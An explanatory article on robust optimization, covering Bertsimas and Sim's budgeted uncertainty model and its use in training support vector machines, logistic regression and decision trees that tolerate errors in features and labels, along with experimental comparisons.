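# Dimitris Bertsimas on robust optimization for adversarially robust classifiers

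## Robust optimization and the price of robustness

Robust optimization is a branch of applied mathematics for making decisions from data that may be wrong. The user specifies a set of possible errors in the data, then looks for the decision that gives the best result under the worst of them. Dimitris Bertsimas, who has taught at MIT since 1988, helped develop the method in the early 2000s, chiefly through a model he built with Melvyn Sim, then a graduate student there. He later applied robust optimization to classifiers with Jack Dunn, Colin Pawlowski and Daisy Zhuo. In *From the Editor*, Bertsimas (2019) described this work as part of a decade-long effort to build machine learning on modern optimization.

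A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into categories, such as e-mails into spam or legitimate mail, or tissue samples into benign or malignant. Each input is a list of numbers, called features, and its category is called its label. To train a classifier, an analyst has a computer choose the rule's coefficients so that the rule makes few mistakes on examples with known labels. The analyst then judges the classifier by its out-of-sample accuracy, the share of correct predictions on data not used in training.

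A support vector machine multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, and the sign of the total gives the label. The boundary between the two classes is therefore flat, and training aims for a wide margin on either side of it. The hinge loss is zero for a training point on the correct side with a margin of at least 1, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. Logistic regression converts the same kind of weighted sum into a probability, and training picks the coefficients that make the observed labels most probable. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether a patient is over 60. The answers lead along branches to an end point, and every input that arrives there gets the same label.

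Any of these models can overfit, which means matching accidents of the training data that do not recur elsewhere. The usual remedy in the linear models is regularization, which adds a penalty on large coefficients to the training loss. Smaller coefficients also mean that a small change in a feature moves the score less.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, a neural network mislabels a photograph after a change too faint for a person to notice.

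Training a classifier is an optimization problem, with the training examples as its data. An analyst with faulty examples is therefore in much the same position as a planner with faulty cost or demand figures, and researchers developed robust optimization for the planner's problem.

### Planning for the worst case

The simplest setting is a linear program, in which one chooses quantities $x$ to maximize a linear objective $c'x$ subject to linear constraints $Ax \le b$. In a factory, $x_j$ might be the amount of product $j$ to make, with each row of $A$ listing how much of one scarce resource a unit of each product uses. Some of those numbers are forecasts and others are imprecise measurements. Practitioners usually solve the nominal model, which treats the best guesses as exact.

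This can go badly wrong because the best solution to a linear program normally leaves no slack in some of its constraints. Nemirovski (2012), in *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*, reports tests on 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a standard library of test problems. In 13 of them, random changes of 0.01% in the uncertain data led to violations of more than 50% in some constraints.

The robust version replaces each constraint $a'x \le b$ with the demand that it hold for every $a$ in an uncertainty set $U$. If $U$ is a continuous region, that is an infinite list of constraints. But they all hold exactly when the worst one does:

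$$\max_{a \in U} a'x \le b.$$

The mathematical work is to solve the inner maximization over the uncertainty set $U$ and rewrite the result in finite form. This finite problem is the robust counterpart. Whether a computer can solve it quickly depends heavily on the shape of $U$.

Robust optimization describes errors with a set, whereas stochastic programming, the older approach, assigns them a probability distribution and requires each constraint to hold with probability at least, say, 99%. Nemirovski objects that there is often no natural distribution to assign, and that even with one, such constraints are usually intractable. Some constraints also need to hold all the time, not just most of it. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, give the example of bridges, where a small unplanned change in the forces can make the structure severely unstable.

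In *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2011), Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis compared robust and exact stochastic optimization on a portfolio problem. They divided money among ten risky assets and cash, using 300 months of past returns, and traded expected return against the probability of a loss. Solving eight instances of the exact problem took about 5.2 hours, while solving 600 robust problems took a little under ten minutes. On the original data the exact portfolios were necessarily better, though the best robust ones came close. After random changes of up to 2% in the returns, at least one robust approach beat every exact portfolio. This was a single random trial, though the paper describes it as typical. Probabilities are still useful, since someone who knows the distribution and has time to solve the exact problem gives something up by replacing the distribution with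 an uncertainty set.

### Soyster's model and the ellipsoids

Robust optimization goes back to Soyster's (1973) *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*. Soyster let each column of the matrix $A$ range over a convex set and showed that the worst-case problem is again a linear program. In that program, every coefficient takes its worst possible value at the same time, which Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call extremely conservative. In a constraint with 200 uncertain coefficients, the planner accepts a worse objective value to protect against a coincidence that will practically never happen.

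By Nemirovski's account the field then ignored the subject for over two decades, until its revival around 1997. Laurent El Ghaoui and Hervé Lebret treated least-squares problems with uncertain data that year, and with François Oustry they extended the approach to semidefinite programs in 1998. Working independently, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, laid out a general theory for convex problems. Both groups favoured ellipsoids as uncertainty sets. An ellipsoid has no corners, so it leaves out the cases where all the coefficients reach their extremes together. If coefficient $j$ can stray by at most $\hat a_j$ from its nominal value, the constraint under the simplest ellipsoid becomes

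$$\sum_j a_j x_j + \Omega \sqrt{\sum_j \hat a_j^2 x_j^2} \le b,$$

where Ω sets the size of the ellipsoid. The square root is the drawback. The problem remains convex and solvable, but it is no longer linear, and that hurts most in mixed-integer optimization, where some variables must be whole numbers.

### The budget Γ

In *The Price of Robustness* (2001, published in 2004), Bertsimas and Sim sought a model that was less conservative than Soyster's but still linear. They reasoned that the uncertain coefficients are unlikely to all deviate from their nominal values at once. In a constraint with a set $J$ of $n$ uncertain coefficients, each coefficient may lie anywhere in the interval $[a_j - \hat a_j,\ a_j + \hat a_j]$, but at most Γ of them may differ from their nominal values $a_j$. The user sets this budget Γ anywhere between 0 and $n$.

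An error in coefficient $j$ can raise the left-hand side of the constraint by at most $\hat a_j |x_j|$. (The absolute value is there because the harmful direction is up when $x_j$ is positive and down when it is negative.) The worst case within the budget therefore hits the Γ coefficients for which this quantity is largest, and the constraint becomes

$$\sum_j a_j x_j + \beta(x,\Gamma) \le b, \qquad \beta(x,\Gamma) = \max_{S \subseteq J,\ |S| = \Gamma}\ \sum_{j \in S} \hat a_j |x_j|.$$

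The protection term β is the sum of the Γ largest deviations. The model reduces to the nominal model when Γ = 0, because β is then zero, and to Soyster's model when Γ = $n$. The budget Γ can also be fractional. With Γ = 2.5, two coefficients deviate fully and a third deviates by half.

As it stands, the formula is no use to a linear-programming solver. It contains a maximum over subsets, and with 200 coefficients and Γ = 34 there are about $10^{38}$ of them. Two steps remove the difficulty. The first turns the choice of a subset into a small linear program, in which $u_j$ is the fraction of its full deviation that coefficient $j$ uses:

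$$\beta(x,\Gamma) = \max \sum_{j \in J} \hat a_j |x_j|\, u_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j \in J} u_j \le \Gamma, \quad 0 \le u_j \le 1.$$

Allowing fractional $u_j$ changes nothing when Γ is a whole number, because the best choice is still to set $u_j = 1$ for the Γ largest deviations and 0 for the rest.

The second step is duality. Every linear program has a dual, a companion problem built from the same numbers, and when the original is a maximization the dual is a minimization with the same optimal value. In this case the dual is

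$$\min\ \Gamma z + \sum_{j \in J} p_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad z + p_j \ge \hat a_j |x_j|, \quad z \ge 0, \quad p_j \ge 0.$$

The gain comes from having a minimum in place of a maximum. To show that a maximum is below some limit, one has to check every candidate. To show that a minimum is below it, one candidate is enough. So the solver can treat $z$ and the $p_j$ as ordinary extra variables and search for them along with $x$:

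$$\sum_j a_j x_j + \Gamma z + \sum_{j \in J} p_j \le b, \qquad z + p_j \ge \hat a_j y_j, \qquad -y_j \le x_j \le y_j,$$

with $z$, $p_j$ and $y_j$ all at least 0. The variables $y_j$ stand in for the absolute values. Everything is linear again. If some of the $x_j$ must be whole numbers, the robust problem is a mixed-integer linear program just as the nominal one was.

The two forms agree in a small example where, for some $x$, the three possible deviations $\hat a_j|x_j|$ are 3, 2 and 1, and the right-hand side $b$ is 20.

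| Γ | Sum of the Γ largest deviations | A best dual solution | Room left for the nominal left-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | z = 3, p = (0, 0, 0): 1·3 + 0 = 3 | 17 |
| 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 | z = 2, p = (1, 0, 0): 2·2 + 1 = 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | z = 1, p = (2, 1, 0): 3·1 + 3 = 6 | 14 |

### How often the protection fails

The constraint cannot fail if the number of coefficients that move stays within the budget Γ, but in practice more may move. Bertsimas and Sim analyze that case under the fairly mild assumption that the errors are independent and each is symmetric around zero within its interval. The user does not need to know anything else about the distributions.

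Write each error as a fraction $\eta_j$ of its largest possible size, so that $\eta_j$ lies between −1 and 1. Because the protection term has already set aside room for the Γ largest deviations, the constraint can fail only if a weighted sum $\sum_j \gamma_j \eta_j$ reaches Γ, where no weight $\gamma_j$ exceeds 1. Markov's inequality, applied to the exponential of θ times this sum, bounds the probability by $\exp(n\theta^2/2 - \theta\Gamma)$ for any positive θ. The choice θ = Γ/$n$ makes that as small as possible:

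$$P(\text{violation}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{\Gamma^2}{2n}\right).$$

The $n$ in the denominator means that Γ has to grow only with the square root of the number of uncertain coefficients to hold the bound at 1%, because independent errors tend to cancel. Bertsimas and Sim also prove a sharper bound, which certain distributions attain. By that bound, keeping the risk at 1% with 2,000 uncertain coefficients requires a Γ of 105, about 5% of them. With 200 coefficients, Γ is 33.9, or 17%. With 10 it is 8.2, or 82%, and with 5 it must cover all of them, as in Soyster's method.

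The exponential bound is also loose for very small problems. In the example with deviations 3, 2 and 1, setting Γ = 2 gives a bound of 51%, but the constraint can fail only if all three errors go the wrong way, which has a probability of at most 12.5%.

### What protection cost in the experiments

Bertsimas and Sim tested the model on a knapsack problem, choosing from 200 items to maximize total value without exceeding a weight limit of 4,000. They drew the nominal weights at random from 20 to 29 and the values from 16 to 77, and let each true weight differ from the nominal one by up to 10%. Each item is either taken or left, so this is a mixed-integer problem, and the robust versions took between 0.05 and 50 seconds to solve on a Pentium II. Without protection against weight variation, the best selection had a total value of 5,592.

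| Γ | Bound on the probability of overload | Value of the load | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 44.9% | 5,585 | 0.13% |
| 14.1 | 17.6% | 5,557 | 0.63% |
| 25.5 | 4.19% | 5,531 | 1.09% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 59.4 | 0.0018% | 5,456 | 2.43% |
| Full protection (Soyster) | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

A planner who accepts a risk of 0.57% gives up 1.54% of the value, a bit over a quarter of the loss under full protection. This is because the items have similar weights, so each extra unit of Γ lowers the value by about the same amount, while the bound on the risk falls faster and faster.

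The results were much less favourable for PILOT4, a problem from the NETLIB library. No constraint in it has more than 29 uncertain coefficients, and Bertsimas and Sim let each one vary by 2%. Full protection worsened the objective by 7.11%. Relaxing the protection to a risk figure of 2.28% reduced the loss only to 6.90%, and even at a risk of 50% the loss was 3.68%. The method works best when a constraint has many independent uncertain coefficients, because their deviations then largely cancel, and PILOT4 has too few per constraint for much cancelling.

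The independence assumption is also restrictive. If one common cause moves all the coefficients together, as when a single regression model predicts every asset's return, the errors do not cancel and the bound above does not apply. Bertsimas and Sim handle this case by letting Γ count the underlying sources of error instead of the coefficients, which requires the user to know those sources. The budget set can also be more cautious than an ellipsoid. When Bertsimas and Sim matched the two approaches' probability bounds, the ellipsoid's protection term could be smaller by a factor of up to about $n^{1/4}$, but the two terms were similar on average, and they called the comparison inconclusive. In the ten-asset portfolio problem of Bertsimas and colleagues, the budget set gave rather conservative portfolios on the original data but was the least affected by noise.

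Even so, the model has spread. *When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?* (2026) counts the budgeted set among the most popular in practice. How to choose the intervals and the budget remains an open problem. According to *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026), it is still largely unknown, more than twenty years on, how to build such sets from data in a principled way. The same problem arises with classifiers, where Γ can limit the number of wrong labels in a training set.

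The "price of robustness" is the objective value that the user gives up for protection, measured as the optimum of the nominal problem minus the optimum of the robust one. In the knapsack problem it is 86 units of value at Γ = 36.8 and 309 at full protection. Bertsimas gave a practical example in a March 2026 lecture at MIT, reported in MIT News' *On algorithms, life, and learning*. Other methods for scheduling ships through the Panama Canal aimed at up to 48 vessels a day and at times ran into serious problems, whereas the robust schedule moved 45 and was always feasible. The price here is three vessels a day, which somewhat overstates the loss because the canal moved fewer than 48 on days when the tighter schedule broke down.

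## Classifiers that allow for wrong features and labels

Training data can have errors in the features, the labels or both. *Robust Classification* (Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of each type of error. In a standard breast cancer data set, software computes the features of a tumour, such as the radius and texture of the cell nuclei, from digitized images, so the features are only as accurate as the images and the software. In a survey on contraception, the label is the method a woman reports using, and some respondents may not have answered truthfully. The paper defines an uncertainty set for each type of error and derives robust counterparts of support vector machines, logistic regression and decision trees.

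### Errors in the features

Let training point $i$ have features $x_i$ and a label $y_i$ of +1 or −1. A linear classifier with coefficients $w$ and threshold $b$ gives the point a score of $w \cdot x_i - b$. The point's margin is $y_i(w \cdot x_i - b)$, which is positive when the classifier predicts the label correctly, and its hinge loss is $\max\{1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i - b),\ 0\}$.

In the feature-robust model, the true features are $x_i + \Delta x_i$, where the error $\Delta x_i$ can be anything with $\|\Delta x_i\|_q \le \rho$. The subscript $q$ stands for the chosen norm, and ρ is the radius. In the ℓ∞ norm, for example, the size of an error is the largest change in any one feature, so every feature may be off by up to ρ. Training minimizes the total hinge loss under the worst such errors:

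$$\min_{w,b}\ \max_{\|\Delta x_i\|_q \le \rho}\ \sum_i \max\{1 - y_i(w \cdot (x_i + \Delta x_i) - b),\ 0\}.$$

Each point has its own error, independent of the others, so the inner maximization splits into one small problem per point. An error $\Delta x_i$ changes the margin by $y_i\, w \cdot \Delta x_i$. The most that an error of size 1 can take off the margin is, by definition, the dual norm of $w$, written $\|w\|_{q^*}$, and an error of size ρ can take off ρ times as much. The robust counterpart is therefore

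$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(w \cdot x_i - b) - \rho\|w\|_{q^*} \ge 1 - \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

If the errors are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients), and the problem is still a linear program.

For example, a classifier with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$ gives the point $x = (1, 0.5)$, labelled +1, a margin of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so its hinge loss is zero. With ρ = 0.2 in the ℓ∞ norm, the worst error lowers the first feature by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2, which moves the point to (0.8, 0.7) and cuts the margin to 0.9. The formula gives the same margin, $1.5 - 0.2\|w\|_1 = 1.5 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.9$. The hinge loss rises to 0.1. In the Euclidean (ℓ2) norm, the same radius would leave a margin of about 1.05 and no loss, because it doesn't allow both features to be off by the full 0.2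 at once.

Logistic regression differs only in its loss function, which is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ for a point with margin $m$. This loss always falls as the margin grows, so the worst error is the same as before and the same reduced margin goes into the formula. In the example, the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.34.

An analyst seldom knows the right radius ρ, so Bertsimas and colleagues train the classifier with several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on validation data. The candidates include ρ = 0, which gives the nominal model.

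Bertsimas and colleagues credit the result for support vector machines to Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, and note that El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis (in 2003) and Harrington and colleagues (in 2010) had derived similar results for logistic regression. Bertsimas and colleagues add the treatment of label errors, the combination of feature and label errors, and the robust trees.

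### The link with regularization

The term $\rho\|w\|_{q^*}$ penalizes large coefficients, just as regularization does. For a point with a margin of 1 or less, the robust loss is the ordinary hinge loss plus $\rho\|w\|_{q^*}$. If all $n$ training points had margins of 1 or less, the total would be the hinge loss plus $n\rho\|w\|_{q^*}$, which is a regularized support vector machine. The two models differ only on points with wider margins. The point in the example has a robust loss of 0.1, whereas the regularized model would add the full penalty of 0.6.

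Xu and colleagues obtained an exact match by using a different uncertainty set. They put no separate limit on each point, only a limit $c$ on the sizes of all the errors added together. They also assume that no flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly. The worst-case loss is then the ordinary hinge loss plus $c\|w\|_{q^*}$, for two reasons:

- Whatever the coefficients, at least one training point is on the wrong side of the boundary. Its hinge loss is already positive, so spending the whole budget $c$ on that point raises the loss by the full $c\|w\|_{q^*}$.
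- No other way of spending the budget does more harm, because an error of size $s$ never raises a point's loss by more than $s\|w\|_{q^*}$, and the sizes add up to at most $c$.

The standard support vector machine penalizes the squared ℓ2 norm, but this only changes which penalty weight gives which classifier. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that Bertsimas and Fertis found the same equivalence independently, and Fertis proved it in a 2009 doctoral thesis at MIT. Bertsimas and Copenhaver later studied when robustness and regularization are equivalent in linear and matrix regression.

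If the usual penalty already protects against feature errors, then adding robustness to a standard support vector machine, as Trafalis and Gilbert did in 2007, protects against them twice. Bertsimas and colleagues call this "double-counting" and avoid it by dropping the penalty and using the plain hinge loss as the nominal model. This makes ρ easier to interpret, but it also makes the nominal model weaker than the support vector machine used in practice, so an improvement over it may be no more than regularization would have achieved.

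Robustness is less closely linked to ordinary regularization in logistic regression. For a small radius, robustness increases each point's loss by roughly $\rho\|w\|_{q^*}$ times the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. The increase is therefore almost zero for points that the model classifies confidently and correctly, whereas an ordinary penalty does not depend on the data.

Xu and colleagues explain why protection against errors in the training data should help on new data that may contain no errors. They treat the new points as a perturbed copy of the training points. If the space of possible inputs is divided into small cells, the share of training points in each cell approaches the share of new points there as the samples grow. Almost every new point can then be paired with a nearby training point that has the same label. A classifier whose loss stays low when the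 training points move that short distance will also do well on the new points. This argument applies to very large samples, however. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features, and with dozens of features no realistic data set would fill them.

Xu and colleagues also criticize uncertainty sets that give every point its own radius, like the one in *Robust Classification*. Such a set allows every point to have its worst error at once, as Soyster's model did with the coefficients of a constraint. The smallest set of this type that contains all the errors allowed by a total budget $c$ permits errors adding up to $c$ times the number of points, and the penalty can grow by the same factor. Bertsimas and colleagues are therefore not quite right to call their result equivalent to the theorem of Xu and colleagues, which requires a shared budget. The criticism of separate radii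 matters less when validation data determine ρ, since a smaller radius can offset the larger penalty.

### Errors in the labels

For labels, Bertsimas and colleagues use a shared budget, which allows any of the training labels to be wrong, but at most Γ in total. They say earlier methods for handling wrong labels in support vector machines were mostly heuristics, tested mainly on artificial or deliberately corrupted data.

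A wrong label reverses the sign of the margin. A point with margin $m$ therefore has a hinge loss of $\xi = \max\{1 - m, 0\}$ if its label is right and $\varphi = \max\{1 + m, 0\}$ if it is wrong. Here are three points with margins of 2, 0.5 and −1:

| Margin | Loss if the label is right (ξ) | Loss if the label is wrong (φ) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

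The total loss is 2.5 if all the labels are right. With Γ = 1, the worst case is an error in the first label, which raises the total to 5.5. The change in loss from a label error always increases with the margin, so the worst errors are in the labels of the points that the classifier gets right most confidently. Label-robust training therefore discourages very large margins.

Finding the worst Γ labels is the same kind of problem as finding the worst Γ coefficients in a linear constraint, and duality again turns the maximum into a minimum:

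$$\min\ \sum_i \xi_i + \Gamma q + \sum_i r_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad q + r_i \ge \varphi_i - \xi_i, \quad q \ge 0, \quad r_i \ge 0.$$

The losses $\xi_i$ and $\varphi_i$ depend on $w$ and $b$, which are also variables in the optimization. A linear program can require $\xi_i$ to be at least the hinge loss but cannot force the two to be equal, and because $\xi_i$ has a minus sign in the constraint, overstating it relaxes the constraint. Bertsimas and colleagues fix both losses at their exact values by adding two binary variables for each training point, which turns the linear program into a mixed-integer problem.

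Those extra variables are unnecessary, although the paper does not point this out. Let $r'_i = r_i + \xi_i$. The objective becomes $\Gamma q + \sum_i r'_i$, the condition $r_i \ge 0$ becomes $r'_i \ge \xi_i$, and the other constraint becomes $r'_i \ge \varphi_i - q$. Now neither loss has a minus sign. Since each is the larger of zero and a linear expression, the whole problem is a linear program:

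$$\min\ \Gamma q + \sum_i r'_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad r'_i \ge 1 - m_i, \quad r'_i \ge 1 + m_i - q, \quad r'_i \ge 0, \quad q \ge 0,$$

where $m_i = y_i(w \cdot x_i - b)$. For the three points above, $q = 3$ allows $r' = (0, 0.5, 2)$, and the total is again 5.5. There is also a general reason to expect this. For any fixed choice of wrong labels, the total hinge loss is a convex function of $w$ and $b$, and the maximum of several convex functions is convex. The much longer solving times that the paper reports for label-robust support vector machines are therefore probably avoidable.

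The paper's version of logistic regression does not need integer variables either. A wrong label adds $m$ to the loss of a point with margin $m$, because $\log(1 + e^{m}) - \log(1 + e^{-m}) = m$. The worst-case loss is therefore the ordinary loss plus the sum of the Γ largest positive margins.

The robust-in-both model combines the two uncertainty sets. Up to Γ labels can be wrong, and every margin shrinks by $\rho\|w\|_{q^*}$ whether or not its label is correct. If the shrinkage is 0.6, the three points have a total loss of 3.7 with correct labels and 7.3 with the worst single label error. The substitution that removes the yes-or-no variables also works here.

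Setting ρ, Γ or both to zero recovers the feature-robust, label-robust and nominal classifiers, so a search over both parameters includes them. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore call the classifier that is robust to errors in both features and labels the strongest. But the classifier that scores best on validation data is not always the best on new data, and comparing more candidates makes it more likely that the top score is partly due to chance.

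### Robust decision trees

The usual methods for training a decision tree, such as CART, choose one question at a time, taking whichever looks best at that moment. Bertsimas and Dunn showed in 2017 how to choose all the questions together by solving a single mixed-integer optimization problem. The robust version builds on that formulation because robust optimization requires an explicit optimization problem.

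Each question compares one feature with a threshold. A training point goes left if its value is below the threshold and right otherwise, and the feature-robust model requires it to go the same way for every error within the radius ρ. Since only one feature is involved, an error can change the value by at most ρ, whichever norm is used. A point that goes left must therefore have a value below the threshold even after adding ρ, and a point that goes right must reach the threshold even after subtracting ρ, so no training point may lie within ρ of the threshold of any question it reaches. If the tree asks whether a patient is over 60 and ρ is two years, no patient in the training set who reaches that question can be aged between 58 and 62.

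The model protects against wrong labels at the end points of the tree, called leaves. The majority label in each leaf must lead by at least 2Γ, because Γ errors can move Γ points from the majority to the minority. With Γ = 3, a leaf with 30 training points needs a majority of at least 18 to 12. The model also adds Γ errors to the count for each leaf, so it adds 12 errors for a tree with four leaves, even though at most three labels in the whole training set are wrong.

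These are hard constraints and can rule out every tree. This happened on one data set in the paper's timing tests, with ρ = 0.01 and up to 10% of the labels wrong.

Justin, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts*, object that the feature-robust tree solves only a "simpler (conservative) proxy" for the true worst-case problem, which is to find the tree that classifies the most training points correctly after the worst permitted errors. In the true problem, a point may lie close to a threshold, and it counts as one mistake if an error can push it into a leaf with the wrong label. The 2019 model forbids such a point, even if the split would classify many other points correctly.

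Justin and colleagues illustrate this with nine points that have a single feature, whose value can move by up to 1. The best tree for the true problem splits at 6. The points at 5 and 6 can cross the threshold, so the tree makes two mistakes in the worst case. The 2019 model does not allow that tree. The best tree it allows splits at 2 and misclassifies the points at 3, 4 and 5. They describe the restriction as a requirement that each point keep the same prediction under every permitted error. The constraints are stricter than that, since they forbid a point near a threshold even if the leaves on both sides give it the same label.

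The proxy is simpler, though, because it only adds a constant to constraints that the nominal tree already has, while an exact method has to keep track of every leaf that each point could reach. Vos and Verwer (2022), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, found a direct way to do this. They let a point go both left and right at a question if its possible values fall on both sides of the threshold, and they count it as an error if any leaf it can reach has the wrong label. A standard solver can then minimize the number of worst-case errors in one step.

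Vos and Verwer tested several versions of this method on eight data sets, with three radii for each. The best version had an average adversarial accuracy (the share of test points still classified correctly under attack) of 73.5%, compared with 69.2% for the weakest method tested. It started from a tree built by GROOT, a fast method that chooses one question at a time. On the training data, GROOT's trees were within 5% of the provable optimum in most cases, so finding an optimal tree improved accuracy little there. For most data sets, the solver could prove a tree optimal only up to a depth of two questions.

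They also derived a limit on the worst-case accuracy of any classifier. If two training points have different labels and their ranges of possible values overlap, no classifier can be right about both in the worst case. Any classifier must therefore make at least as many worst-case errors as the largest number of such pairs that share no points. For a data set on blood donors, a radius of 0.1 (with features scaled to run from 0 to 1) is already so large that no classifier can beat one that always predicts the more common label. The same radius has no effect on the limit for a data set on printing defects, so a sensible radius depends on the problem.

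Justin and colleagues also solve the worst-case problem exactly, but for whole-number and categorical data such as survey answers. They replace the separate radius for each point with one budget for the whole training set, and each change uses part of that budget. They criticize separate radii for the same reason that Xu and colleagues had in work on support vector machines. For a given tree, the algorithm finds the change to each point that would make the tree misclassify it while using the least budget. It applies these changes, starting with those that use the least, until the budget runs out. It then adds the result to the problem as a new constraint, looks for a better tree, and repeats.

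Justin and colleagues tested this on 12 data sets, with 5,000 randomly shifted copies of the test data for each setting. Compared with optimal trees without protection, the robust trees raised worst-case accuracy by up to 12.48% and average accuracy by up to 4.85%. But for the budgets that worked best, they were on average 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate on data that had not shifted. Justin and colleagues report that their trees also did better overall than those of Bertsimas and colleagues, in both worst-case and average accuracy. They point out that as the radius grows, the 2019 model eventually allows only a tree with no questions. Their own trees also shrink as the budget grows, and at the largest budget they tested, the median tree had no questions.

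Both exact methods protect only against wrong features. An exact version for labels would still favor the tree with the fewest mistakes in the nominal problem, because Γ wrong labels add Γ mistakes to the worst-case count of any tree that classifies at least Γ training points correctly. The label protection in the 2019 trees changes the result only because it also requires a clear majority in each leaf, which the exact problem does not.

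## What the experiments on classifiers showed

Bertsimas and colleagues first tested the robust classifiers on artificial data, where they knew the correct boundary, and then on 75 real data sets. The theory suggests that a feature-robust model should be about as accurate as a regularized one, because protecting against feature errors is very similar to regularization. Any further accuracy from robust training probably comes from protecting against wrong labels.

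### Artificial data with outliers

Each artificial data set had 60 points with two features. Twenty-five points with the label +1 lay scattered around (1.5, 1.5), and 25 with the label −1 around (−1.5, −1.5). The other ten were outliers, spread more widely around the origin, with labels chosen at random. Three quarters of the points served for training and the remaining 15 for choosing ρ, Γ or the regularization penalty. The test set consisted of 10,000 fresh points from the two clusters, without outliers. These are the average errors over 2,000 runs:

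| Training | Support vector machine | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 2.57% | 2.72% |
| Regularized | 2.64% | 2.69% |
| Feature-robust | 2.52% | 2.70% |
| Label-robust | 2.40% | 2.45% |
| Robust-in-both | 2.36% | 2.44% |

The standard errors are 0.02 to 0.03 points, so sampling error does not explain the advantage of the last two rows. Raw error rates understate that advantage, because the two clusters overlap and even the true boundary misclassifies about 1.7% of the test points. Compared with nominal training, robust-in-both training removed about a quarter of the error above that 1.7%. The difference was greatest in the runs with high error. At the 90th percentile, the regularized support vector machine had an error of 3.94%, against 3.33% for the robust-in-both version.

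Most of the improvement comes from the label protection, and the design of the test favors it. The ten outliers have random labels, so about five of the 60 labels are wrong relative to the true boundary, which is the kind of error Γ describes. Nothing in the design resembles measurement error in the features, and feature robustness barely helped. Bertsimas and colleagues say that the label uncertainty sets did best on these simple problems, and they conclude that the choice of uncertainty set may be critical.

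### Seventy-five real data sets

The real data sets came from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection that researchers often use for such comparisons. They had between 47 and 245,057 examples and up to 857 features. In each, the task was to tell the first class from all the others. Bertsimas and colleagues trained each model on 60% of the examples, chose its parameters on another 20%, retrained it on both parts together, and measured its accuracy on the last 20%. They averaged the results over five random splits.

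Nobody knows how many features or labels in these data sets are wrong, and the test examples presumably contain the same kinds of error as the training examples. The experiment therefore measures whether robust training improves ordinary prediction, not how well a model withstands a known amount of error.

The three methods the paper starts from are no longer strong competitors. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) ranked 41 methods on 98 classification data sets. Tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of mostly synthetic tables, took the first eleven places, and the best linear model came 36th. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), as of September 2026 tuned conventional neural networks still led on very large data sets and on those where the test examples come from a new group or a later period.

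The support vector machine made robust to uncertainty in both features and labels was more accurate than the nominal version on 39 data sets, less accurate on 20 and equally accurate on 16. The same comparison gave 40 wins, 20 losses and 15 ties for logistic regression, and 33 wins, 24 losses and 18 ties for decision trees. If the robust and nominal methods were equally good, a lead as large as the one for support vector machines or logistic regression would arise by chance about 2% of the time, and one as large as the lead for decision trees nearly 30% of the time.

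The result for trees is even weaker. The baseline was CART, so part of any gain may come from choosing all the questions together rather than from robustness. Bertsimas and colleagues also compare the robust trees with nominal trees trained by the same kind of solver, which isolates the effect of robustness. Their figures add up to 24 wins, 28 losses and 23 ties for the robust trees, with accuracy about 0.3 points lower on average, so robustness by itself did not improve the trees overall.

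### A rule for when robustness helps

The gains were concentrated in data sets with many features on which the nominal model did poorly. Bertsimas and colleagues turned this into a rule, which recommends robust training if

$$\log_{10}(p) \ge 0.05a - 2.5,$$

where $p$ is the number of features and $a$ is the nominal model's accuracy on its own training data, in percent. With 100 features the left-hand side is 2, so the rule recommends robust training if the nominal accuracy is at most 90%. With 10 features the limit is 70%, and with more than about 316 features the rule always holds.

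| Baseline | Data sets where the rule holds | Wins, losses, ties there | Average gain there (points) | Average gain elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal support vector machine | 21 | 14, 4, 3 | 5.3 ± 1.9 | −0.2 ± 0.3 |
| Nominal logistic regression | 20 | 17, 2, 1 | 4.0 ± 1.0 | 0.4 ± 0.3 |
| CART | 14 | 9, 3, 2 | 1.3 ± 0.9 | −0.3 ± 0.5 |

In the editorial that introduced the paper, Bertsimas wrote that the experiments reveal trends that do not depend on the method. The table supports this, since all three robust classifiers gained more where the rule holds. Bertsimas and colleagues take this to mean that robustness helps most on hard problems. Part of the explanation is surely simpler, since a model that is already 99% accurate cannot gain five points.

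Bertsimas and colleagues write that the rule predicts a significant improvement "with high accuracy", but they did not try it on new data. They picked the numbers 0.05 and 2.5 by hand to separate the data sets where robust models had done well from the rest, and the gains in the table come from those same 75 data sets.

A single data set, hill-valley, also accounts for much of the 5.3 points. The nominal support vector machine was right 58.8% of the time on it, and the robust-in-both version 96.2%. Without hill-valley, the average gain where the rule holds would be about 3.7 points. Nominal logistic regression, which is also linear and unprotected, scored 99.3% on the same data. So a linear model could classify this data well, and the large gain reflects a failure of the unregularized support vector machine.

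### Against regularized models

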